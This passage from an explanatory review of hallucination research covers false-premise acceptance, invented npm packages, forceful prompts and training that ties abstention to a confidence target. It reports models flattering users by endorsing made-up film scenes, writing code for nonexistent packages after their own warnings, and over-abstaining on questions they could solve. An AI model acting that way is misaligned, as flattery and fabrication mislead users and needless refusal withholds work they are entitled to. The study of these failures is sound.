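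Claude Sonnet 4 confirmed a scene in only 7% of the films, but more than 7% of them have one. It must therefore have failed to confirm some real references, so its low figure came partly from a general reluctance to agree. The grader was another language model and made some mistakes, so small differences in the table don't mean much.

In another test, the user named two favourite scenes that the same model had invented earlier. DeepSeek's reasoning model accepted 65% of these false scenes and Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 59%, compared with 13% for GPT-5, 11% for Grok 4 and very few for Claude Opus 4. Gemini and DeepSeek often praised the user's choice and explained why the scene was moving.

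Most of the falsehoods that models accepted were ones they had correctly rejected when asked to check them. These look like errors despite knowledge, caused by how the user raised the subject. But a model could have been wrong when it wrote and checked the statement, and right when it agreed with the user. The researchers acknowledge that they can't rule this out without an independent record of what happens in each film.

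GPT-5 accepted far fewer of its own falsehoods than of the Hitler scenes. One likely reason is that its falsehoods often contradicted a specific plot point, such as whether a prisoner was recaptured. A passing mention of Hitler could occur in almost any film, so the model had less reason to reject it.

### Requests that sound already approved

Programmers face a similar problem when they ask for code that uses something nonexistent. In *Refusing the Impossible*, Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026) gave 17 open models 270 programming requests designed to be impossible or faulty. Some named an invented software package, and others asked for an algorithm that mathematicians have proved can't exist. Overall, the models hallucinated on 54% of the requests and refused 31%. The remaining replies legitimately avoided the problem, for example by correcting a misspelled name.

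One request was for help with "dotenv-vault-lite", a package that has never existed on npm, the main registry for JavaScript. DeepSeek-V3.2 supplied an installation command, usage examples, configuration options and a security tip. Sixteen of the 17 models responded as if the package existed. Such answers are dangerous because an attacker can register the made-up name and wait for programmers to install the package.

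The wording around the task made a difference. Dasu and colleagues introduced the requests in ten ways.

| How the request presented the task | Hallucinated |
|---|---|
| An example for internal documentation | 64% |
| Part of modernizing a service | 63% |
| "Here's a task", followed by an order to write it | 61% |
| A bare command | 58% |
| Something a tech lead had asked for | 56% |
| Work on a deadline | 52% |
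| Programming together as a pair | 50% |
| "How can I...", asking for a minimal example | 49% |
| "Quick question, how do I...?" | 44% |
| A learner asking to be shown how | 43% |

The models hallucinated about 21 percentage points more often (95% interval 8 to 34) when the request was for internal documentation than when it was a casual question or came from a learner. Rates for requests with a deadline or from a boss fell in between, so pressure doesn't seem to be the main cause. Dasu and colleagues think the rate depends on whether the task sounds like approved, routine work or like an open question.

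The evidence for this is weaker than a proper experiment would provide. Each request appeared with only one introduction, and each introduction with between 21 and 32 requests, so some introductions may have had harder requests. The order of the introductions stayed the same after the researchers adjusted for the type of request, which strengthens the evidence somewhat. Repeating every request with all ten introductions would remove the differences in difficulty.

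The content of a request mattered more than how the user asked. The models invented uses for fictional npm packages with correctly spelled names 94% of the time, but mishandled misspelled names of real packages only 14% of the time. Larger models were much better at recognising mathematical impossibilities, but only somewhat better at noticing that a package didn't exist.

On 91 similar tasks that did have solutions, the models wrongly refused only once in 1,547 attempts. In 19% of the hallucinations, the model warned that something might not exist or might be impossible, then wrote the code anyway. Asking whether a task is possible before asking for the code might prevent some of these errors, though the study didn't test this. It also didn't include closed models such as Claude or GPT-6.

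### Demands that forbid a refusal

It would be natural to expect more errors the harder a user pushes. Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Tone Matters*, tested this with 600 artificial images in which the detail in question was missing or unreadable, such as the name on a badge. They put five increasingly forceful prompts to three small open models:

1. Ask whether the name is clearly visible, yes or no.
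2. Ask the model to attempt to transcribe it.
3. Tell it to transcribe the name accurately.
4. Say that it is required to provide the name.
5. Demand the name immediately, "without refusal, explanation, or deviation".

The hallucination rate rose sharply from the first prompt to the second in all three models. After that, it did not rise steadily, falling for Qwen3-VL at the third prompt, Qwen2-VL at the fourth and MiniCPM-V at the fifth.

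The sharp rise at the start is weak evidence about the effect of tone, because the first prompt sets a different task. It asks whether a detail is there, so the model can answer "no", while a model asked to transcribe a missing name has to produce one or object. The rise is better read as evidence that asking for a missing detail causes more fabrication than asking whether it is there.

Hong and colleagues suggest that very forceful language triggers the models' safety training and makes them refuse. They didn't test this explanation, and the two Qwen models still fabricated confidently when given the harshest prompt. The scoring may also rate some refusals too favorably. In one example, a model replied to the final demand that it couldn't disclose the name on the badge for privacy reasons. That counts as a refusal rather than a hallucination, even though it implies that there was a name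 to read.

### Whether raising the rate is easier than lowering it

There is a simple argument that raising the hallucination rate should be easier than lowering it. Let C, W and A again be the shares of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions. An instruction could in principle raise W by as much as C + A, because a model can replace any correct answer with a false one and any abstention with a guess. It can do this without knowing which of its answers are wrong. To lower W without reducing C, the model has to identify its wrong answers and either withhold them or correct them using facts it already has.

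Requests can most clearly raise the hallucination rate on facts the model has learned. A model that can name the capital of France can also name the wrong city on request, but no instruction can make it supply a birthday it never learned.

The effect of telling a model to guess depends on how often it already does. In the *Nature* study by Kalai and colleagues, telling GPT-5 mini never to abstain added 56 wrong answers per hundred questions. Equivalently, allowing it to abstain removes those 56 wrong answers and loses only six correct ones. A model that already answers nearly everything, as o4-mini did, has little room to get worse in this way.

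When the evidence is in front of the model, a request can also lower the rate with little loss of correct answers. In Madhusudhan and colleagues' experiment with documents, a warning stopped GPT-5 from inventing answers to about half of the unanswerable questions, and the model still gave nearly as many correct answers. That change was bigger than any Le Jeune and colleagues got by asking for brevity. The accidental increases varied widely between models, and some models showed none.

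A fair test would ask the same model the same questions with three kinds of instruction: one meant to lower the rate, one neutral and one meant to raise it. The questions should include some that the model reliably answers correctly, some that it usually gets wrong and some that have no answer, because the argument implies a different result for each. The instructions meant to raise the rate should include ordinary requests, such as one for a short answer, as well as an explicit request for false statements. None of the studies described here made that comparison.

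## Enforcing a chosen error rate by training or by an external rule

Stating a 90% accuracy target in the prompt made the leading models of 2025 abstain more, but at best about 74% of their remaining answers were right. A developer who needs a model to meet the target can either train it until its abstentions follow the target in the prompt, or let it answer everything and have a separate program withhold the least confident answers, as Moon's did.

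### Training a model to follow the target

In reinforcement learning, a model writes several replies to a question, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring replies more likely. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) used this to try the most direct approach, which they called Explicit Risk Thresholding. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, on mathematical questions. For each question, they picked a random target, stated it in the prompt using the wording that Kalai and colleagues had proposed, and scored each reply with the penalty that matches the target.

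The method failed. The model learned to abstain, but changing the target in the prompt had little effect on how often it did. It abstained too much even at a target of zero, where wrong guesses carry no penalty, and was often less accurate than a model with ordinary training. Wu and colleagues attributed this to noise from training on so many targets at once, and switched to another method.

*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) identifies a more specific cause and introduces a method based on it, RLEC.

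### How the target dropped out of the training signal

Explicit Risk Thresholding used GRPO, a common training algorithm that compares replies to the same question with one another. It works in three steps:

1. Score each reply in the group.
2. Subtract the group's average score.
3. Divide the result by the group's standard deviation, which measures how spread out the scores are.

The final number is the reply's "advantage". It determines how strongly training encourages or discourages that reply.

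Suppose a group of eight replies contains four abstentions and four wrong answers.

| | Target of 50% | Target of 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Score for an abstention | 0 | 0 |
| Score for a wrong answer | −1 | −9 |
| Group average | −0.5 | −4.5 |
| Abstention, after subtracting the average | +0.5 | +4.5 |
| Wrong answer, after subtracting the average | −0.5 | −4.5 |
| Standard deviation | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Advantage of an abstention | +1 | +1 |
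| Advantage of a wrong answer | −1 | −1 |

Before the division, a mistake counts nine times as much at the 90% target as at the lower one. The division makes the two columns identical, so the model gets no signal to be more cautious at the higher target.

The same thing happens in any group with only two different scores. If a share ρ of the replies has the higher score, their advantage is √((1 − ρ)/ρ) and that of the others is −√(ρ/(1 − ρ)), and neither formula contains the target. If all the replies have the same score, every advantage is zero. The advantages can depend on the size of the penalty only in a group that contains correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and He and colleagues found that such groups were rare and became rarer during training.

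Two months earlier, Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, had derived a related result for models that already abstain on nearly everything. When a group contains at most one answer, the division turns every penalty into a penalty of 1, which corresponds to a 50% target. A developer who sets a penalty of 4.5 wants the model to answer only when it is more than 82% likely to be right, but in these groups training also encourages answers that are between 50% and 82% likely to be right.

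RLEC leaves out the division and keeps the subtraction. That restores the target but causes a new problem, because the penalty grows without limit as the target approaches 100%, and a few questions with high targets can then dominate the training. He and colleagues therefore multiply all three scores by (1 − p)^b, where p is the target. If an answer has probability q of being right, it now earns on average

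(1 − p)^(b − 1) × (q − p)

This is above zero exactly when q is above p, so changing b doesn't change when the model should answer. Setting b = 0 gives the original scores, while setting b = 1 limits the penalty for an error to one point. RLEC raises b steadily from 0 to 1, which gives the model a strong signal about the target early in training and smaller, more stable updates later.

He and colleagues also tested these choices separately. When they restored the division, abstention rates at targets of 10%, 50% and 90% nearly overlapped again. Doubling the group to 16 replies didn't fix Explicit Risk Thresholding. With b fixed at 0, the model distinguished the targets but its abstention rate fluctuated sharply, and with b fixed at 1 it never learned to distinguish them. These tests support the explanation better than the algebra alone, although the researchers trained each version only once.

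### How well the trained model follows the target

He et al. trained two open models, with 4 billion and 30 billion parameters, on 30,000 problems. Half were mathematics problems and half were reading questions, some of which lacked the paragraphs needed to answer them. The prompt told the model to give a final answer only if its confidence was at least p, and otherwise to say that it wasn't sure. The researchers then tested the models on eight sets of questions in mathematics, science and factual knowledge.

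| Target, 4B model | Abstained | Right, of questions answered | Correct, of all questions | Wrong, of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 19% | 68% | 55% | 26% |
| 90% | 49% | 81% | 41% | 10% |

(The paper gives the first two results as approximate averages, and the last two columns follow from them.)

Raising the target removed 16 wrong answers and 14 correct ones per hundred questions. Withholding the same number at random would have left 35 correct and 16 wrong, so the model was reasonably good at withholding the wrong ones. But 81% of the answers the model still gave were correct, short of the 90% target in the prompt.

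The 30B model came much closer. Across all the questions combined, its accuracy fell short of the ten targets from 0% to 90% by an average of only 0.1 percentage points, so it can't have missed any target by much more than a point.

Despite that average, both models scored lower on SimpleQA-Verified, the set of hard factual questions, than a program that always abstained would have. When forced to answer, the 4B model got under 5% of these questions right. At targets from 10% to 90%, the models' shortfalls imply that only about 8% of the answers the 4B model chose to give were right, and about 9% for the 30B model.

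He and colleagues explain that such errors often come from missing facts, which this kind of training doesn't supply. That explains why the model lacks correct answers, but not why it answers anyway, since a model with almost none of the facts could still abstain. The training data may be part of the reason. It gave the model practice at judging its own calculations and noticing gaps in a supplied text, but little at judging whether it remembered a fact.

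### One model or a separate model for each penalty

After their prompts about penalties mostly failed, Mohamadi and colleagues also tried training. They trained a separate model for each penalty, so no model had to adjust to a number in the prompt. The table shows their results for Qwen3.5-4B on 2,538 hard problems from MATH, a competition mathematics dataset.

| Penalty in training | Equivalent target | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Right, of questions answered |
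|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 88.5% | 11.4% | 0.1% | 89% |
| 1 | 50% | 87.6% | 6.3% | 6.1% | 93% |
| 2 | 67% | 85.8% | 6.1% | 8.2% | 93% |
| 5 | 83% | 81.8% | 5.2% | 13.0% | 94% |
| 10 | 91% | 62.9% | 2.8% | 34.4% | 96% |

Every model met its target, but that was easy here, because even the model trained without a penalty was right 89% of the time. A penalty of 1 nearly halved the wrong answers and reduced correct answers by less than one per hundred questions. Raising the penalty from 5 to 10 avoided another 2.5 errors per hundred questions but also lost 19 correct answers, which is worthwhile only if an error does about eight times as much harm as a correct answer does good.

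Mohamadi and colleagues argued that a model of limited size can't perform equally well under every penalty and has to specialise. To test this, they trained one model with a varying penalty stated in the prompt. It behaved much like a model trained on the average penalty of 3.6, and changing the penalty in the prompt moved its abstention rate by far less than the 34-point gap between the specialised models.

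RLEC contradicts the strong form of this claim, since one model did learn to respond to many targets. But division by the standard deviation can't fully explain the earlier failures, because Mohamadi and colleagues used a version of the algorithm that leaves it out. They may have stopped too early. Their run lasted 150 steps, while RLEC's lasted nearly 600 and its response to the 90% target became distinct only around the middle. The two experiments also used different models and data. Specialised models may still do better at their own penalties, since He and colleagues didn't train one for each target.

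Training with penalties can also make a model abstain too often. On a set of logic puzzles, Mohamadi and colleagues' model trained with a penalty of 20 ended up abstaining on every question. Che and colleagues explain mathematically how this can happen. If answering loses points on average, training reduces the model's general tendency to answer, even on questions it can solve. Once the model hardly ever answers, it gets almost no feedback that could reverse the change, and the usual constraint that keeps it close to its original behaviour also weakens.

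A developer could easily miss this because the average score rises towards zero as the model stops answering, so the training curve appears to show improvement. In Che and colleagues' tests, a model with 1.5 billion parameters stopped answering questions it could demonstrably still solve. They recommend having the model always give an answer and a confidence score, then using a program to release or withhold the answer.

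### Setting a cut-off outside the model

Wu and colleagues adopted the same arrangement after Explicit Risk Thresholding failed. They trained the model to state a confidence c with each answer and scored it by

v − (c − v)²

where v is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, stating 70% loses an average of 0.21 points through the squared term, while stating 100% loses 0.30. Honest confidence therefore scores best. The same formula results from averaging the scores, suitably rescaled, over every possible target from 0 to 1. The model thus trains for all of them without seeing any.

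The confidence can also come from the model's output probabilities, from the agreement between repeated answers, or from a probe that reads its internal activity. In each case, a developer has to test the scores on questions with known answers to find out what they mean. Suppose a model answers ten such questions, sorted here by confidence.

| Confidence | Result | Errors so far | Error rate if the cut-off is here |
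|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | Correct | 0 | 0% |
| 93% | Correct | 0 | 0% |
| 90% | Correct | 0 | 0% |
| 86% | Correct | 0 | 0% |
| 81% | Wrong | 1 | 20% |
| 74% | Correct | 1 | 17% |
| 70% | Wrong | 2 | 29% |
| 62% | Wrong | 3 | 38% |
| 55% | Correct | 3 | 33% |
| 40% | Wrong | 4 | 40% |

A developer who accepts 20% errors can set the cut-off at 74% and release six answers, while accepting only 10% means setting it at 86% and releasing four. The scores don't have to be true probabilities, as long as they rank right answers above wrong ones. A real test needs far more than ten answers. By the sample-size formula given earlier, measuring a 5% error rate to within two percentage points takes about 460 released answers.

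The cut-off also depends on the mix of questions. Suppose half of the answers are 95% likely to be right and half are 65% likely. A program could release them all and be right 80% of the time. If users stopped asking the easier questions, the program would be right only 65% of the time with the same cut-off. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) makes the general point that the best cut-off depends on both the target and the population of questions, even if the model's chance of being right on each question hasn't changed. Moon's cut-off had the same problem when it was taken from one set of trivia and applied to a harder one.

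### Whether abstention training chooses better

Zhang and colleagues compared external cut-offs with models trained to abstain, with each method answering the same share of questions. They used three open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters and three sets of factual questions.

Training seemed better at first, because TruthRL left fewer wrong answers than a cut-off applied to the original model. TruthRL trains a model by giving it 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error. Zhang and colleagues then separated how much of the difference came from the number of questions the model could answer correctly and how much came from how well each method chose which answers to withhold.

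Of the questions that TruthRL skipped, 84% were ones the original model had got wrong. The figure was only 59% for a cut-off based on the model's output probabilities, but 85% for one based on semantic entropy, a measure of how much the meaning varies between repeated answers. TruthRL was therefore no better than semantic entropy at choosing which answers to withhold. Its remaining advantage came from getting more questions right.

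This suggested a simple alternative of training the model only for accuracy and then applying the cut-off. The table shows the share of answers that were wrong at equal coverage, averaged over the models and question sets. The cut-offs here used a probe.

| Abstention training method | With that method | Cut-off on the original model | Cut-off after accuracy training |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29% | 25% | 21% |
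| TruthRL | 27% | 31% | 26% |
| UCPO | 32% | 26% | 23% |

The combination clearly beat R-Tuning and UCPO but almost tied with TruthRL. It won 17 of 27 comparisons against three versions of TruthRL and averaged 1.5 percentage points better across all 27. The advantage came from Qwen3-8B, where it was about five points. On the other two models, the combination did slightly worse than TruthRL.

The external cut-off has a clearer advantage in control, because a developer can move it to lower these error rates, which are too high for many purposes. TruthRL has no such setting, since a penalty of 1 always means a 50% target. When Zhang and colleagues retrained TruthRL with three different rewards for abstaining, its coverage varied by less than five percentage points in eight of nine cases.

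Mohamadi and colleagues got a less favourable result for cut-offs on the MATH problems. They took a model trained with the same kind of formula as Wu and colleagues', applied a cut-off to its stated confidence, and compared it with their specialised models. At a penalty of 10, the cut-off gave 43% correct answers and 2.6% wrong ones, while the specialised model gave 63% correct and 2.8% wrong. At a penalty of 1, the two methods were nearly equal.

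The quality of the confidence scores probably explains much of this. *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (Rodriguez and Rohrbach, 2026) argues that scoring each answer separately pushes confidence towards 0 or 1, which makes it hard to rank the most confident answers. Its method, CARE, compares answers to different questions and rewards a model for placing right answers above the cut-off and wrong ones below it. If a user accepts 5% errors in mathematics, a model trained the older way could answer only 0.8% of questions, compared with 42.4% for one trained with CARE. Both figures use the cut-off that worked best on the test answers themselves, so a developer who has to set it in advance should expect lower figures.

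### Cost, precision and unfamiliar questions

Training takes more computation at the start. Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, used about 107 hours of processor time on Nvidia A100 chips for 20 training steps on a model with 8 billion parameters. RLEC covers all targets with one training run, while the method of Mohamadi and colleagues needs a separate run for each penalty.

An external program avoids abstention training, but the model has to write every answer, including those the program withholds. For semantic entropy, the model has to write several answers to each question. A probe adds very little work once a developer has fitted it to graded answers, though Zhang and colleagues had to refit theirs after training the model for accuracy. A simple rule such as Hintsanen's gate doesn't need fitting, but it may miss some kinds of error entirely.

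RLEC allows finer control than stated confidence. On problems from the AIME mathematics competition, He and colleagues changed the target one percentage point at a time, and abstention rose steadily. The comparison model, which stated its confidence, used only multiples of ten percent, so cut-offs of 81% and 89% would have had the same effect. Similarly, moving the cut-off from 67% to 83% changed almost nothing in Mohamadi and colleagues' results. Scores from a probe or from output probabilities aren't limited to such coarse steps.

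Finer control didn't give RLEC a clear advantage in accuracy. At equal coverage, the 30B model made about as many errors as one with an external cut-off. He and colleagues report that the 4B version fell short of its targets by an average of 1.3 percentage points, compared with 9.0. But they counted a model that answers nothing as 0% accurate, so a model that met every other target but never stated a confidence of 90% would have an average shortfall of exactly 9.0 points.

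Neither approach transfers reliably to new subjects. After Wu and colleagues trained a model on mathematics alone, the chance that it gave a right answer higher confidence than a wrong one on SimpleQA's factual questions rose from 56% to 70%. But its stated confidence still differed from its actual accuracy by about 46 percentage points on average, so a cut-off of 75% would not have meant 75% accuracy. A developer using an external program can correct for this by grading some answers in the new subject and moving the cut-off. RLEC has no separate cut-off to move, and on SimpleQA-Verified no target up to 90% made its answers reliable.

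### What an ordinary user can do

Anyone can type RLEC's prompt into a chatbot, but it works only on a model trained to respond to it. When He and colleagues gave the same prompt to a model with ordinary accuracy training, its abstention rate hardly changed with the target. They have published their code, so a developer who runs an open model can add the training. A probe also requires access to the model's internals.

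A user can still apply a cut-off by hand, by asking for a confidence percentage with each answer and ignoring answers below a chosen level. How well this works depends on the chatbot. Wu and colleagues measured stated confidence on SimpleQA for several leading models of 2025. A right answer from GPT-5 had higher confidence than a wrong one 84% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning and 56% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5's stated confidence was off by about 10 percentage points on average. Gemini got 55% of the questions right and its stated confidence was off by 45 points, which means that it gave a figure close to 100% nearly every time, so a cut-off would do little to separate its right answers from its wrong ones.

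Before relying on such a number, a user can test the chatbot on questions from their own field whose answers they know. If 45 of 50 answers above the cut-off are right, the true accuracy for similar questions is probably within about eight points of 90%.
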